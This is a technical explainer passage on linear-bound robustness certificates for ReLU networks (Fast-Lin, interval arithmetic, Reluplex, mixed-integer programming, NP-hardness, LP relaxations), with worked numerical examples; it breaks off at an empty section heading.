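# Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN: the 2018 linear-bound robustness certificates for neural networks

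## What a certified radius is

Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN are algorithms that each compute a certified radius for a given input to a trained neural network. Any change to the input smaller than this radius is guaranteed to leave the network's classification unchanged. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN later that year. For a network with more than 10,000 neurons, the computation takes about a minute or less on a single processor core.

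The demand for such guarantees goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that they could change an image classifier's answer by altering the pixels so slightly that a person hardly notices. They named the altered images adversarial examples. On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, changes chosen to fool one network made it misclassify every training image, though the typical change was only 0.065 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise more than four times as strong made the same network err on only 4.3% of images. Testing a network on noisy inputs therefore reveals little about its worst case.

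### Classifier, margin and perturbation ball

In a fully connected network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. Most of what follows uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer has no activation function and produces one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

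Robustness is a matter of differences between scores. If the network predicts class c for an input, and j is some rival class, the margin is

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

the score for c minus the score for j. The prediction holds against that rival while the margin is positive. With ten digits there are nine margins to watch, and the radius for the input as a whole is the smallest of the nine separate radii. The margin is also easy to handle, because subtracting row j of the last weight matrix from row c (and likewise for the biases) turns it into the single output of a slightly modified network. Any method that can bound one output of a network can bound a margin.

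"Small change" needs a definition too. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x₀ contains all inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖p ≤ ε, where the ℓp norm measures the size of the change. Three norms are in common use:

- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel move by up to ε at once;
- the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance;
- the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, so an attacker can spend the whole budget on one pixel or spread it thinly.

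Radii in different norms are not comparable. The same network and image may have an ℓ1 radius of 3 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03.

### The minimum distortion and its two bounds

The minimum distortion of an input, also called its exact radius, is the size of the smallest change that alters its classification. Szegedy and colleagues had already treated finding it as an optimization problem. They looked for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would move an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping its pixels in their valid range. They judged the exact computation hard, so they approximated it.

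An approximation of this kind errs in a known direction. An attack is any procedure that searches for adversarial examples, and when it finds one at distance 0.08, the minimum distortion is at most 0.08. A certificate gives a lower bound. A proof that no change of size up to 0.03 alters the class shows that the minimum distortion is at least 0.03. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) set out both bounds formally a few months before Fast-Lin, and observed that any attack easily yields an upper bound, while a lower bound is hard to find. A certification method is sound if it never certifies a radius larger than the minimum distortion.

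For a very small MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 over 100 images. On the same images, the exact solver Reluplex found an average minimum distortion of 0.078, and the best attack succeeded at an average distortion of 0.081.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is simple enough to work out by hand. Let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  g = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2.25,

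and take the input (1, 0) with an ℓ∞ ball around it. At the input itself both neurons have the value 1 and the margin is 2.25. To find the exact radius, note that two outputs of a ReLU never lie further apart than the two numbers that went in. The numbers here differ by z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, so ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) is at least −2|x₂|. Within the ball |x₂| is at most ε, and hence

g ≥ 2.25 − 2ε.

The margin stays positive throughout the ball for every ε below 1.125. It equals its lower bound, 2.25 − 2ε, at the point (1 + ε, −ε) in the ball, where z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1 + 2ε. At ε = 1.125 the margin there is zero, and any larger ball contains points where it is negative, so the exact radius is 1.125.

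An attack on the same network can easily miss this. Near (1, 0) the margin falls as x₂ falls and does not depend on x₁, so an attack that takes one step in the direction of steepest descent lowers only x₂. Along that path the margin drops at rate 2 until x₂ = −1, where z₁ reaches zero and the first neuron switches off. The margin then drops at rate 1 and reaches zero at x₂ = −1.25. With a budget of 1.2 the attack finds no adversarial example on this path, although the point (2.2, −1.2) lies inside the ball and has a margin of −0.15. A failed attack therefore does not prove that the ball contains no adversarial examples.

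The same thing happens with real networks and much stronger attacks. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an image of an eight that a small network still classified correctly after an attack of 200 gradient steps with 10 random restarts, at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network classify the eight as a two. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how far attacks overshoot the minimum distortion. They started from the adversarial example that a leading attack had found and used Reluplex to test smaller and smaller distances, which bracketed the minimum between a proved lower limit and the closest known adversarial example. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with fewer than 100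 hidden neurons, the attack's ℓ∞ distances were on average about 12% above the exact ones in the 38 of 90 cases where the solver finished. In many individual cases the true distance was 30% or 40% shorter, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. These are good results for an attack, but the network was tiny, and without the solver there was no way to know which of the attack's distances were close to the minimum.

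Defences designed to resist attacks make matters worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all without certificates, and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Attacks adapted to this got around them. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), tests of robustness by attack are still often unreliable because of methodological flaws.

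### Linear functions and stable neurons

A certificate needs a lower bound on the margin that holds at every point of the ball, and a ball contains infinitely many points. For one class of functions this is no obstacle. The minimum of a linear function a·x + c over the ball of radius ε around x₀ is

a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖q,  where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

because a change of size ε can lower a·x by at most ε‖a‖q (Hölder's inequality), and some change attains that limit. The number q is the dual exponent of p. For an ℓ∞ ball q is 1, and the worst change moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient. For an ℓ1 ball q is ∞, and the worst change spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest coefficient. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

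The formula also helps explain why tiny changes can have large effects. If a score depends linearly on 784 pixels, each with a coefficient of size 0.1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 can move the score by 0.784, though no pixel has visibly changed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave linearly in this way.

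A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its neurons determine how many linear pieces meet inside the ball. A neuron's pre-activation bounds are two numbers, l and u, between which its value before activation provably lies over the whole ball. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on throughout the ball and outputs that value unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it is off throughout and outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a linear function can replace its activation function without any error. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning it may be on at some points of the ball and off at others.

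In the example network, z₁ and z₂ are linear in the inputs, with coefficients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both coefficient vectors have ℓ1 norm 2, so the formula gives both neurons the range [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε]. For ε up to 0.5, both neurons are stable and on, so the margin is the linear function z₁ − z₂ + 2.25 = 2x₂ + 2.25, and the formula gives its exact minimum, 2.25 − 2ε. Beyond 0.5, both neurons are unstable, and the formula no longer applies directly to the margin.

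### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to bound a network with unstable neurons is interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore set out in a 1966 book. It replaces each number in the calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it. Gowal and colleagues give the rules for a network. In a layer of weighted sums, the ordinary weights and biases map the midpoints of the incoming intervals to the new midpoints, and the absolute values of the weights map the old half-widths to the new ones. For a ReLU, or any other increasing activation function, the ends of the new interval are the function's values at the ends of the old one. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

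On the example network the first step gives [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε] for both z₁ and z₂, which is exact. After the ReLUs, the first neuron's output is at least max(1 − 2ε, 0) and the second's is at most 1 + 2ε. The lowest margin compatible with these two facts is

max(1 − 2ε, 0) − (1 + 2ε) + 2.25.

Up to ε = 0.5, this bound equals 2.25 − 4ε and falls twice as fast as the true minimum. Above 0.5, the first term stays at zero and the bound becomes 1.25 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.625.

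| ε | Exact minimum of the margin | Lower bound from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.625 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1.125 | 0 | −1.00 |

Interval arithmetic thus certifies a radius of 0.625, a little over half the exact 1.125. The certificate is sound because every interval contains the true range of its neuron. A negative bound, such as the −0.75 at ε = 1, means that the method failed to rule out an adversarial example, but one may not exist.

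The loss comes from the subtraction. z₁ reaches its lowest value only when x₁ = 1 − ε, and z₂ reaches its highest only when x₁ = 1 + ε. No input satisfies both conditions, but interval arithmetic keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, which leaves out the fact that the two neurons share their inputs. This is called the dependency problem. It already occurs at ε = 0.5, where both neurons are stable and the network is exactly linear, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0.25 instead of 1.25.

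*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a toy steering network whose two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and whose output is their difference. With x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5, interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0 and 22, so it cannot show that the steering angle stays below a safe limit of 20. Subtracting the formulas before computing the bounds gives x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, so the angle is always below the limit. Across the paper's experiments, this symbolic method cut the error in the output bounds by about 86%.

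Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds are often loose, but that a network can be trained to keep them tight. Training this way gave better verified accuracy than more elaborate methods. This doesn't help someone who has to certify a network already trained in the ordinary way, which is the case Fast-Lin addresses. Fast-Lin carries linear functions of the input through the layers, so that shared inputs can cancel, and bounds the ReLU of each unstable neuron between two straight lines.

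## Why the exact radius is hard to compute

A certified radius is useful only because the exact radius usually takes too much computation to find. In the two-neuron example, a short argument about ReLUs gave the exact value. There is no such shortcut for networks in general, and the obvious method is to check the on/off patterns of the unstable neurons one at a time.

In the example at ε = 1, both neurons are unstable. Within one on/off pattern, the margin is a linear function of the input. The pattern is defined by linear constraints, with z₁ ≥ 0 if the first neuron is on, z₁ ≤ 0 if it is off, and likewise for z₂. Minimizing a linear function under linear constraints is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Two unstable neurons have four on/off patterns, so there are four such programs.

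| First neuron | Second neuron | Margin | Minimum at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2.25 + 2x₂ | 0.25 |
| off | on | 2.25 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.25 |
| on | off | 2.25 + x₁ + x₂ | 2.25 |
| off | off | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The smallest entry, 0.25, is the exact minimum found earlier. The last pattern occurs at only one point of the ball, (0, 0), and does not occur for any smaller ε.

A network with k unstable neurons can have up to 2ᵏ activation patterns, which is more than a billion when k is 30. Stable neurons don't add to the count. A larger ball tends to leave more neurons unstable, so the search gets harder as ε grows.

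### Reluplex

An exact solver has to avoid visiting most of these patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) does this by extending the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method gives every variable a value. These values always satisfy a set of linear equations, but some may lie outside their permitted ranges. Each step moves one of those into its range and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. The search ends when every value is in range, or when some value cannot be moved into its range, in which case no solution exists.

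Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its value before activation and one for its value after, and at first treats them as independent. The pair may temporarily violate the ReLU relation, just as a single variable may temporarily violate its range. The algorithm repairs the pair by changing one of its values, then updates the rest of the network through the equations that link the variables.

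Katz and colleagues work through a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose sum is the output. They ask whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5 and, to keep it equal to the sum, also raises the first neuron's post-activation value to 0.5. That neuron's pre-activation value is still 0, which violates the ReLU relation, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5 as well. The remaining equations then require x = 0.5 and a pre-activation value of −0.5 at the second neuron, whose output is correctly 0. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution, found without splitting into cases.

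Repairs do not always succeed, so after five repairs to the same pair, the implementation splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It backtracks when a case leads to a contradiction. It also derives tighter ranges from the equations, and a neuron that these ranges show to be stable needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the tighter ranges determined the state of all the others.

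Reluplex can check whether the ball of radius ε contains an input for which another class scores at least as high as the predicted one. If no such input exists, ε is certified; otherwise, Reluplex returns an adversarial example. Repeating this check in a binary search over ε converges to the exact radius.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. They proved several safety properties, which no earlier method could do for networks of that size. In their robustness checks, proving that no adversarial example exists around one input took 6 seconds at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and about four hours at 0.1. On MNIST, where each image has 784 inputs, Weng and colleagues could run Reluplex only on networks with fewer than 100 neurons.

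### Mixed-integer programming

The other exact route leaves the case distinctions to a general-purpose optimizer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each unstable neuron, with value z before activation and y after, by four inequalities and a binary variable a:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1.

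The first and third inequalities force y = 0 when a is 0, and the second and fourth force y = z when a is 1. A mixed-integer solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, then branches on the variables whose values in the solution are not 0 or 1.

Good pre-activation bounds matter a great deal here because a provably stable neuron needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute l and u by interval arithmetic, then use slower linear programs only for neurons that still appear unstable. When they replaced l and u in the inequalities with a single symmetric limit, the average time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour. Their full verifier found exact minimum distortions two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

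### NP-completeness

Both solvers can still take exponential time in the worst case, and there is strong reason to think that no algorithm avoids this. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, so that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

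The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x stands for "not x". For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses, so it reaches the number of clauses exactly when the choice satisfies all of them. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network reaches that output could quickly solve 3-SAT.

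The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, so the construction must stop them from taking values between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the neurons Katz and colleagues had added for this purpose let every value from 0 to 1 through. Their replacement uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also repaired the proof that the problem belongs to NP. An input that satisfies the constraints might have too many digits to serve as a short proof, but the on/off pattern of the ReLUs can always serve as one, because a single linear program can check it. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that the same problem for a network with only identity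 activations reduces to linear programming.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extended this to proving an upper limit on the output over any input region with an interior, which includes every perturbation ball. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) shows that deciding whether an ℓ∞ ball contains an adversarial example is NP-complete, and deciding whether it contains none is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is a short proof that an input is not robust, but unless NP equals coNP, which few expect, some robust inputs have no comparably short proof that they are robust.

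### Why approximation is hard too

For the ℓ1 norm, even approximating the exact radius is hard. The approximation ratio is r₀/r, where r₀ is the minimum distortion and r is the certified radius. Weng and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. Because 0.99 ln n grows without limit, no such algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the exact radius, such as half, on every network. For 10,000 neurons, 0.99 ln n is about 9.1, but this figure only gives a sense of scale because the theorem concerns growth as n increases.

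The proof starts from set cover, another classic problem. An instance consists of n elements and d sets that together contain all of them, and the task is to cover every element with as few sets as possible. Earlier work had shown that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest cover within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Weng and colleagues build a network whose minimum distortion reveals that size:

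1. Each set j gets one input uⱼ, which starts at 0. Raising it towards 1 corresponds to choosing the set.
2. Two ReLUs per set compute tⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ − 1 + 1/d) − ReLU(1/d − uⱼ). This is positive only when uⱼ exceeds 1 − 1/d, so a half-chosen set counts for nothing.
3. For each element i, the network takes the largest tⱼ among the sets that contain i. The result is positive exactly when the input has chosen a set that covers i.
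4. The output is the smallest of these results over all elements. It is positive exactly when the chosen sets cover everything.

At the starting point, every tⱼ and the output equal −1/d. The classification changes when the output becomes positive. This requires a full cover, and each set in the cover adds just over 1 − 1/d to the ℓ1 distortion. The minimum distortion is therefore the size of the smallest cover times 1 − 1/d. For example, if the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the smallest cover has two sets and the minimum distortion is 2 × ⅔ = 4/3. An algorithm that approximated the distortion well would approximate set cover equally well, and no efficient algorithm can do that unless P = NP.

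The theorem applies to both the lower bounds from certificates and the upper bounds from attacks. Multiplying a lower bound by its guaranteed ratio gives an upper bound with the same ratio, and dividing an upper bound by its ratio gives a lower bound, so a given ratio is equally hard to guarantee for either kind.

The result has two limitations. First, n is the number of elements in the set cover theorem but the number of neurons in the network theorem, and the constructed network has more neurons than the instance has elements. The proof does not account for this difference, which could affect the constant 0.99 but not the logarithmic growth. Second, the construction depends on the ℓ1 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, raising every input by the same amount produces no more distortion than raising one input by that amount, so the minimum distortion would be 1 − 1/d regardless of the size of the smallest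 cover.

### What this leaves open about trained networks

These theorems concern the worst case. They rule out an efficient algorithm that works on every network, but they do not show that any particular trained network is hard, or that a fast certificate must be loose on it. A network that encodes a set-cover instance has little in common with one trained to classify digits.

Measurements by Tjeng and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of verification depends far more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. They compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, at ε = 0.1. The network trained to minimize a certified bound on its worst-case error had on average 121 unstable neurons per image, and verification took 3.5 seconds, while the network trained on adversarial examples had 546 and took 136 seconds. On a network of 107,496 ReLUs,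 the solver left only 0.31% of the test images undecided after 20 minutes each, but on a network with 500 ReLUs, about 298 of them unstable, it left more than 16% undecided. All of these networks had some form of robust training, so the figures are weaker evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that exact verification can remain hard even when a little randomness is added to the weights, so the hard cases do not all depend on delicately chosen weights. Real networks thus lie somewhere between the easy and the hard cases, and a user cannot count on an exact answer in reasonable time.

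### Linear programming without the search

The exact methods already contain a cheaper one. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed the graph of an unstable ReLU in a triangle. With z and y again standing for the values before and after activation, the triangle consists of the points that satisfy

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The boundary of the third inequality is the straight line joining the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The inequalities of Tjeng and colleagues give the same triangle if a may take any value from 0 to 1. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU between l and u, although *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that tighter regions exist for several neurons taken together.

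Ehlers used the triangles to speed up an exact search. A logic solver fixes the states of some neurons, and a linear program with triangles for the rest checks whether that partial pattern can still lead to a solution. If it cannot, the search discards every pattern that extends it. Without the search, solving one linear program that minimizes the margin gives a certificate. Every real input in the ball satisfies all the constraints, so the program's minimum is never above the true minimum. It may be lower, because the triangles also allow combinations of values that no input produces.

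In the example network at ε = 1, both neurons have l = −1 and u = 3, and the upper side of each triangle is y ≤ ¾(z + 1). The margin is y₁ − y₂ + 2.25, so the program makes y₁ as small and y₂ as large as the triangles permit. What remains is to minimize

max(z₁, 0) − ¾(z₂ + 1) + 2.25

over the ball. Since z₂ = z₁ − 2x₂ and x₂ is at least −1, z₂ is at most z₁ + 2. There are two cases:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then z₂ is at most 2, and the expression is at least −¾ · 3 + 2.25 = 0.
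- If z₁ ≥ 0, the expression is at least z₁ − ¾(z₁ + 3) + 2.25 = ¼z₁, which is also at least 0.

The point (1, −1) attains this value, so the program's minimum is exactly 0. The true margin there is 0.25. The whole difference arises because the second neuron outputs 2, but its triangle allows 2.25.

For any ε from 0.5 up to the exact radius of 1.125, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 1.75 − 2ε + 1/(4ε). This bound falls as ε grows and reaches zero at ε = 1, so the triangle program certifies a radius of 1.0, compared with 0.625 for interval arithmetic.

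This example needed only one linear program because the bounds l and u in the first hidden layer follow directly from the formula for linear functions. The bounds in deeper layers do not, so Ehlers starts from interval arithmetic and then solves two linear programs for every neuron, one for its lowest possible value and one for its highest. Tighter bounds make narrower triangles, which can tighten the bounds further.

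Weng and colleagues compared their algorithms with two versions of this method, LP-Full and LP. LP-Full solves linear programs for the neurons of every layer, while LP takes the hidden neurons' bounds from Fast-Lin and solves a linear program only for the margin. LP is much faster, but its triangles are at least as wide, so it cannot certify a larger radius than LP-Full. For the ℓ2 norm, both need a more general and usually slower solver, because linear constraints cannot describe an ℓ2 ball exactly.

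In a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the second layer alone requires up to 2,048 linear programs at each ε. The binary search for the radius tries up to 15 values of ε, so one image and one rival class can require up to about 30,000 programs. LP-Full was infeasible on networks of this size, and even LP was too slow to use on networks with more than about 4,000 neurons.

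## Fast-Lin: enclosing each ReLU between parallel lines

Fast-Lin replaces the triangle around each unstable ReLU with the band between two parallel lines. The lower bound on the margin is then a linear function of the input, and its minimum over the perturbation ball is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖q, so Fast-Lin doesn't need a linear-programming solver.

### The two lines

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, and let s = u/(u − l), a number between 0 and 1. Weng and colleagues use the inequalities

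sz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s(z − l)  for l ≤ z ≤ u.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line has the same slope, s, and passes through the origin. It stays below the ReLU on both sides of zero because sz is less than z for positive z, and sz is negative for negative z, where the ReLU outputs zero.

The vertical distance between the lines is −sl, which equals u|l|/(u + |l|). This is also the largest error of either line, reached by the upper line at z = 0 and by the lower line at both ends of the range. The distance is always less than the smaller of |l| and u, so a barely unstable neuron introduces little error. With l = −0.01 and u = 3 the error stays below 0.01, but with l = −1 and u = 3 it can reach 0.75. The band has exactly twice the area of the triangle, and all the extra area lies below the ReLU.

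Every line that Fast-Lin uses for a neuron has the same slope, d. For an unstable neuron, d = s. A stable neuron needs no band, and d = 1 if it is always on or 0 if it is always off.

In the example network at ε = 1, both neurons have l = −1 and u = 3, so s = 0.75. The margin is

g = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2.25.

A lower bound on g needs a low value for ReLU(z₁), which has a positive coefficient, and a high value for ReLU(z₂), which has a negative one. The first neuron therefore gets its lower line, 0.75z₁, and the second its upper line, 0.75(z₂ + 1):

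g ≥ 0.75z₁ − 0.75(z₂ + 1) + 2.25 = 0.75(z₁ − z₂) + 1.5 = 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

x₁ has cancelled, which could not happen in interval arithmetic. Since x₂ is at least −1, the margin is at least 0. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.75 at the same ε, and the true minimum is 0.25.

The triangle program also gave 0, although its relaxation is tighter. The two bounds agree because the program reaches its minimum at (1, −1), where z₁ = 0 and the lower line coincides with the ReLU. Given the same l and u, the triangle program can give a tighter bound than Fast-Lin but never a looser one, since each triangle lies inside the corresponding band.

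The result depends on treating the margin as one output. Suppose the rival's score is ReLU(z₂) and the predicted class's score is ReLU(z₁) + 2.25. If we bound the scores separately, the predicted class scores at least 1.5 and the rival at most 3, so the margin is at least −1.5. This bound is worse than the one from interval arithmetic, because the two score bounds rely on different inputs and each includes the error of its own line. Weng and colleagues first describe this separate comparison, then improve on it by subtracting the rows of the last weight matrix before computing anything else.

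### Two hidden layers

With more layers, Fast-Lin removes the ReLUs one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. For two hidden layers, write the network as

z = W₁x + b₁,  y = ReLU(z),
z′ = W₂y + b₂,  y′ = ReLU(z′),
g = w·y′ + b₃,

where w is the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. Suppose for now that l and u are known for every hidden neuron. The derivation has four steps.

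1. **Replace the second layer of ReLUs.** A neuron with a positive weight wᵣ gets its lower line and one with a negative weight gets its upper line. Both lines have slope dᵣ, so either way the coefficient of z′ᵣ is a′ᵣ = wᵣdᵣ. The upper line also contributes a constant, −a′ᵣlᵣ. Here a′ᵣ and lᵣ are both negative, so this constant lowers the bound by |a′ᵣ||lᵣ|.
2. **Substitute z′ = W₂y + b₂.** The bound becomes v·y plus constants, where v = a′W₂. This is again a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, the same form as at the start.
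3. **Replace the first layer of ReLUs.** The sign of vᵢ now selects the line for neuron i. The new coefficient is aᵢ = vᵢdᵢ, and each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient lowers the bound by |aᵢ||lᵢ|.
4. **Substitute z = W₁x + b₁.** What remains is linear in the input, with coefficients a₀ = aW₁.

Altogether,

g(x) ≥ a₀·x + a·b₁ + a′·b₂ + b₃ − P,

where P adds up the constants |a||l| of the unstable neurons with negative coefficients in both layers. Each replacement can only lower the expression, at every point of the ball, so the inequality holds throughout it.

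The example network can serve as the first layer of a slightly deeper one. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of its two ReLUs, and add a second hidden layer and a new margin:

p = y₁ − y₂,  q = y₁ + y₂,  g = ReLU(q) − ReLU(p) + 2.

At ε = 1 the first-layer lines give bounds on p and q:

1.5x₂ − 0.75 ≤ p ≤ 1.5x₂ + 0.75,
1.5x₁ ≤ q ≤ 1.5x₁ + 1.5.

In the ball x₁ runs from 0 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 1, so p lies between −2.25 and 2.25 and q between 0 and 4.5. The q neuron is always on. The p neuron is unstable, with slope 0.5, and because it enters the margin with a negative sign it gets its upper line:

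g ≥ q − 0.5(p + 2.25) + 2 = q − 0.5p + 0.875.

Substituting for q and p turns this into 0.5y₁ + 1.5y₂ + 0.875. Both coefficients are positive, so both first-layer neurons get their lower lines, and

g ≥ 0.375z₁ + 1.125z₂ + 0.875 = 1.5x₁ − 0.75x₂ + 0.875.

The bound has its minimum, 0.125, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. This is positive, so Fast-Lin certifies ε = 1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1, so it cannot certify this ε.

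Fast-Lin works backwards from the margin. It first adds up everything that y₁ contributes, finds a total coefficient of +0.5, and so uses only the first neuron's lower line. Working forwards would mean keeping a lower and an upper linear function of the input for each neuron and combining them at the next layer. Inserting the lower function for q and the upper function for p into the margin would then give 1.5x₁ − 0.75x₂ + 0.5, which has a minimum of −0.25. This bound is looser because it uses the first neuron's lower line inside q and its upper line inside p.

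In this example, Fast-Lin's final lower bound on the margin is 0.125, while the true minimum is 2. Most of the gap comes from the p neuron and the lower lines. ReLU outputs are never negative, so 0.5y₁ + 1.5y₂ is at least zero, and using that fact alone would have raised the bound to 0.875. The bound doesn't reflect this because the lower line sz is negative when z is negative. For the same reason, Fast-Lin can be looser than interval arithmetic. For a single output ReLU(z₁) at ε = 1, its lower bound is −0.75, while interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum of 0. CROWN reduces this looseness by choosing other lower slopes.

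### The general recursion

For any number of layers, steps 1 and 2 simply repeat. Let the network have m weight matrices W₁ to Wₘ and hence m − 1 hidden layers, and let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with the slopes d of layer k on its diagonal. Weng and colleagues define

Aₘ₋₁ = WₘDₘ₋₁,
Aₖ₋₁ = AₖWₖDₖ₋₁  for k from m − 1 down to 1,

with D₀ the identity matrix. Row j of Aₖ holds the coefficients that the neurons of layer k have in the bound on output j, and row j of A₀ holds the coefficients of the inputs. If a is an entry of that row in some Aₖ and l is the lower bound of the corresponding neuron, the bounds on output j are

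lower(x) = A₀x + C − sum of |a||l| over unstable neurons with a < 0,
upper(x) = A₀x + C + sum of |a||l| over unstable neurons with a > 0,

where C = bₘ + A₁b₁ + … + Aₘ₋₁bₘ₋₁ collects the biases. All terms refer to row j. Over the ball, the smallest value of the lower bound is lower(x₀) − ε‖A₀‖q, and the largest value of the upper bound is upper(x₀) + ε‖A₀‖q. Only this last step depends on the norm, which is why the same code handles ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls.

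The two bounds share the matrix A₀ and the constant C because the lines are parallel. An upper bound on the output reverses every choice of line: neurons with positive coefficients get their upper lines and neurons with negative coefficients get their lower lines. If the lines had different slopes, reversing the choice would change the coefficient passed to the layer below, and the two bounds would need separate matrices. With equal slopes, the coefficient is multiplied by d whichever line the sign selects. Only the constants differ. In the one-layer example, reversing the lines gives

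1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≤ g ≤ 1.5x₂ + 3.

The distance between the two bounds is the same at every point of the ball. It equals the sum of |a||l| over all unstable neurons, and in this example each of the two unstable neurons contributes 0.75. An unstable neuron loosens the bounds a lot if its lower bound l is far below zero and its coefficient a is large in magnitude, and not at all if a is zero.

Equal slopes also save computation, because one diagonal matrix Dₖ applies to every row and the whole backward pass reduces to ordinary matrix multiplication. With different slopes, the factor applied to a neuron would depend on the sign of its coefficient, which varies from one output to the next, so each row would need its own set of slopes. Weng and colleagues chose the parallel lower line for speed rather than for tightness.

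### Pre-activation bounds and cost

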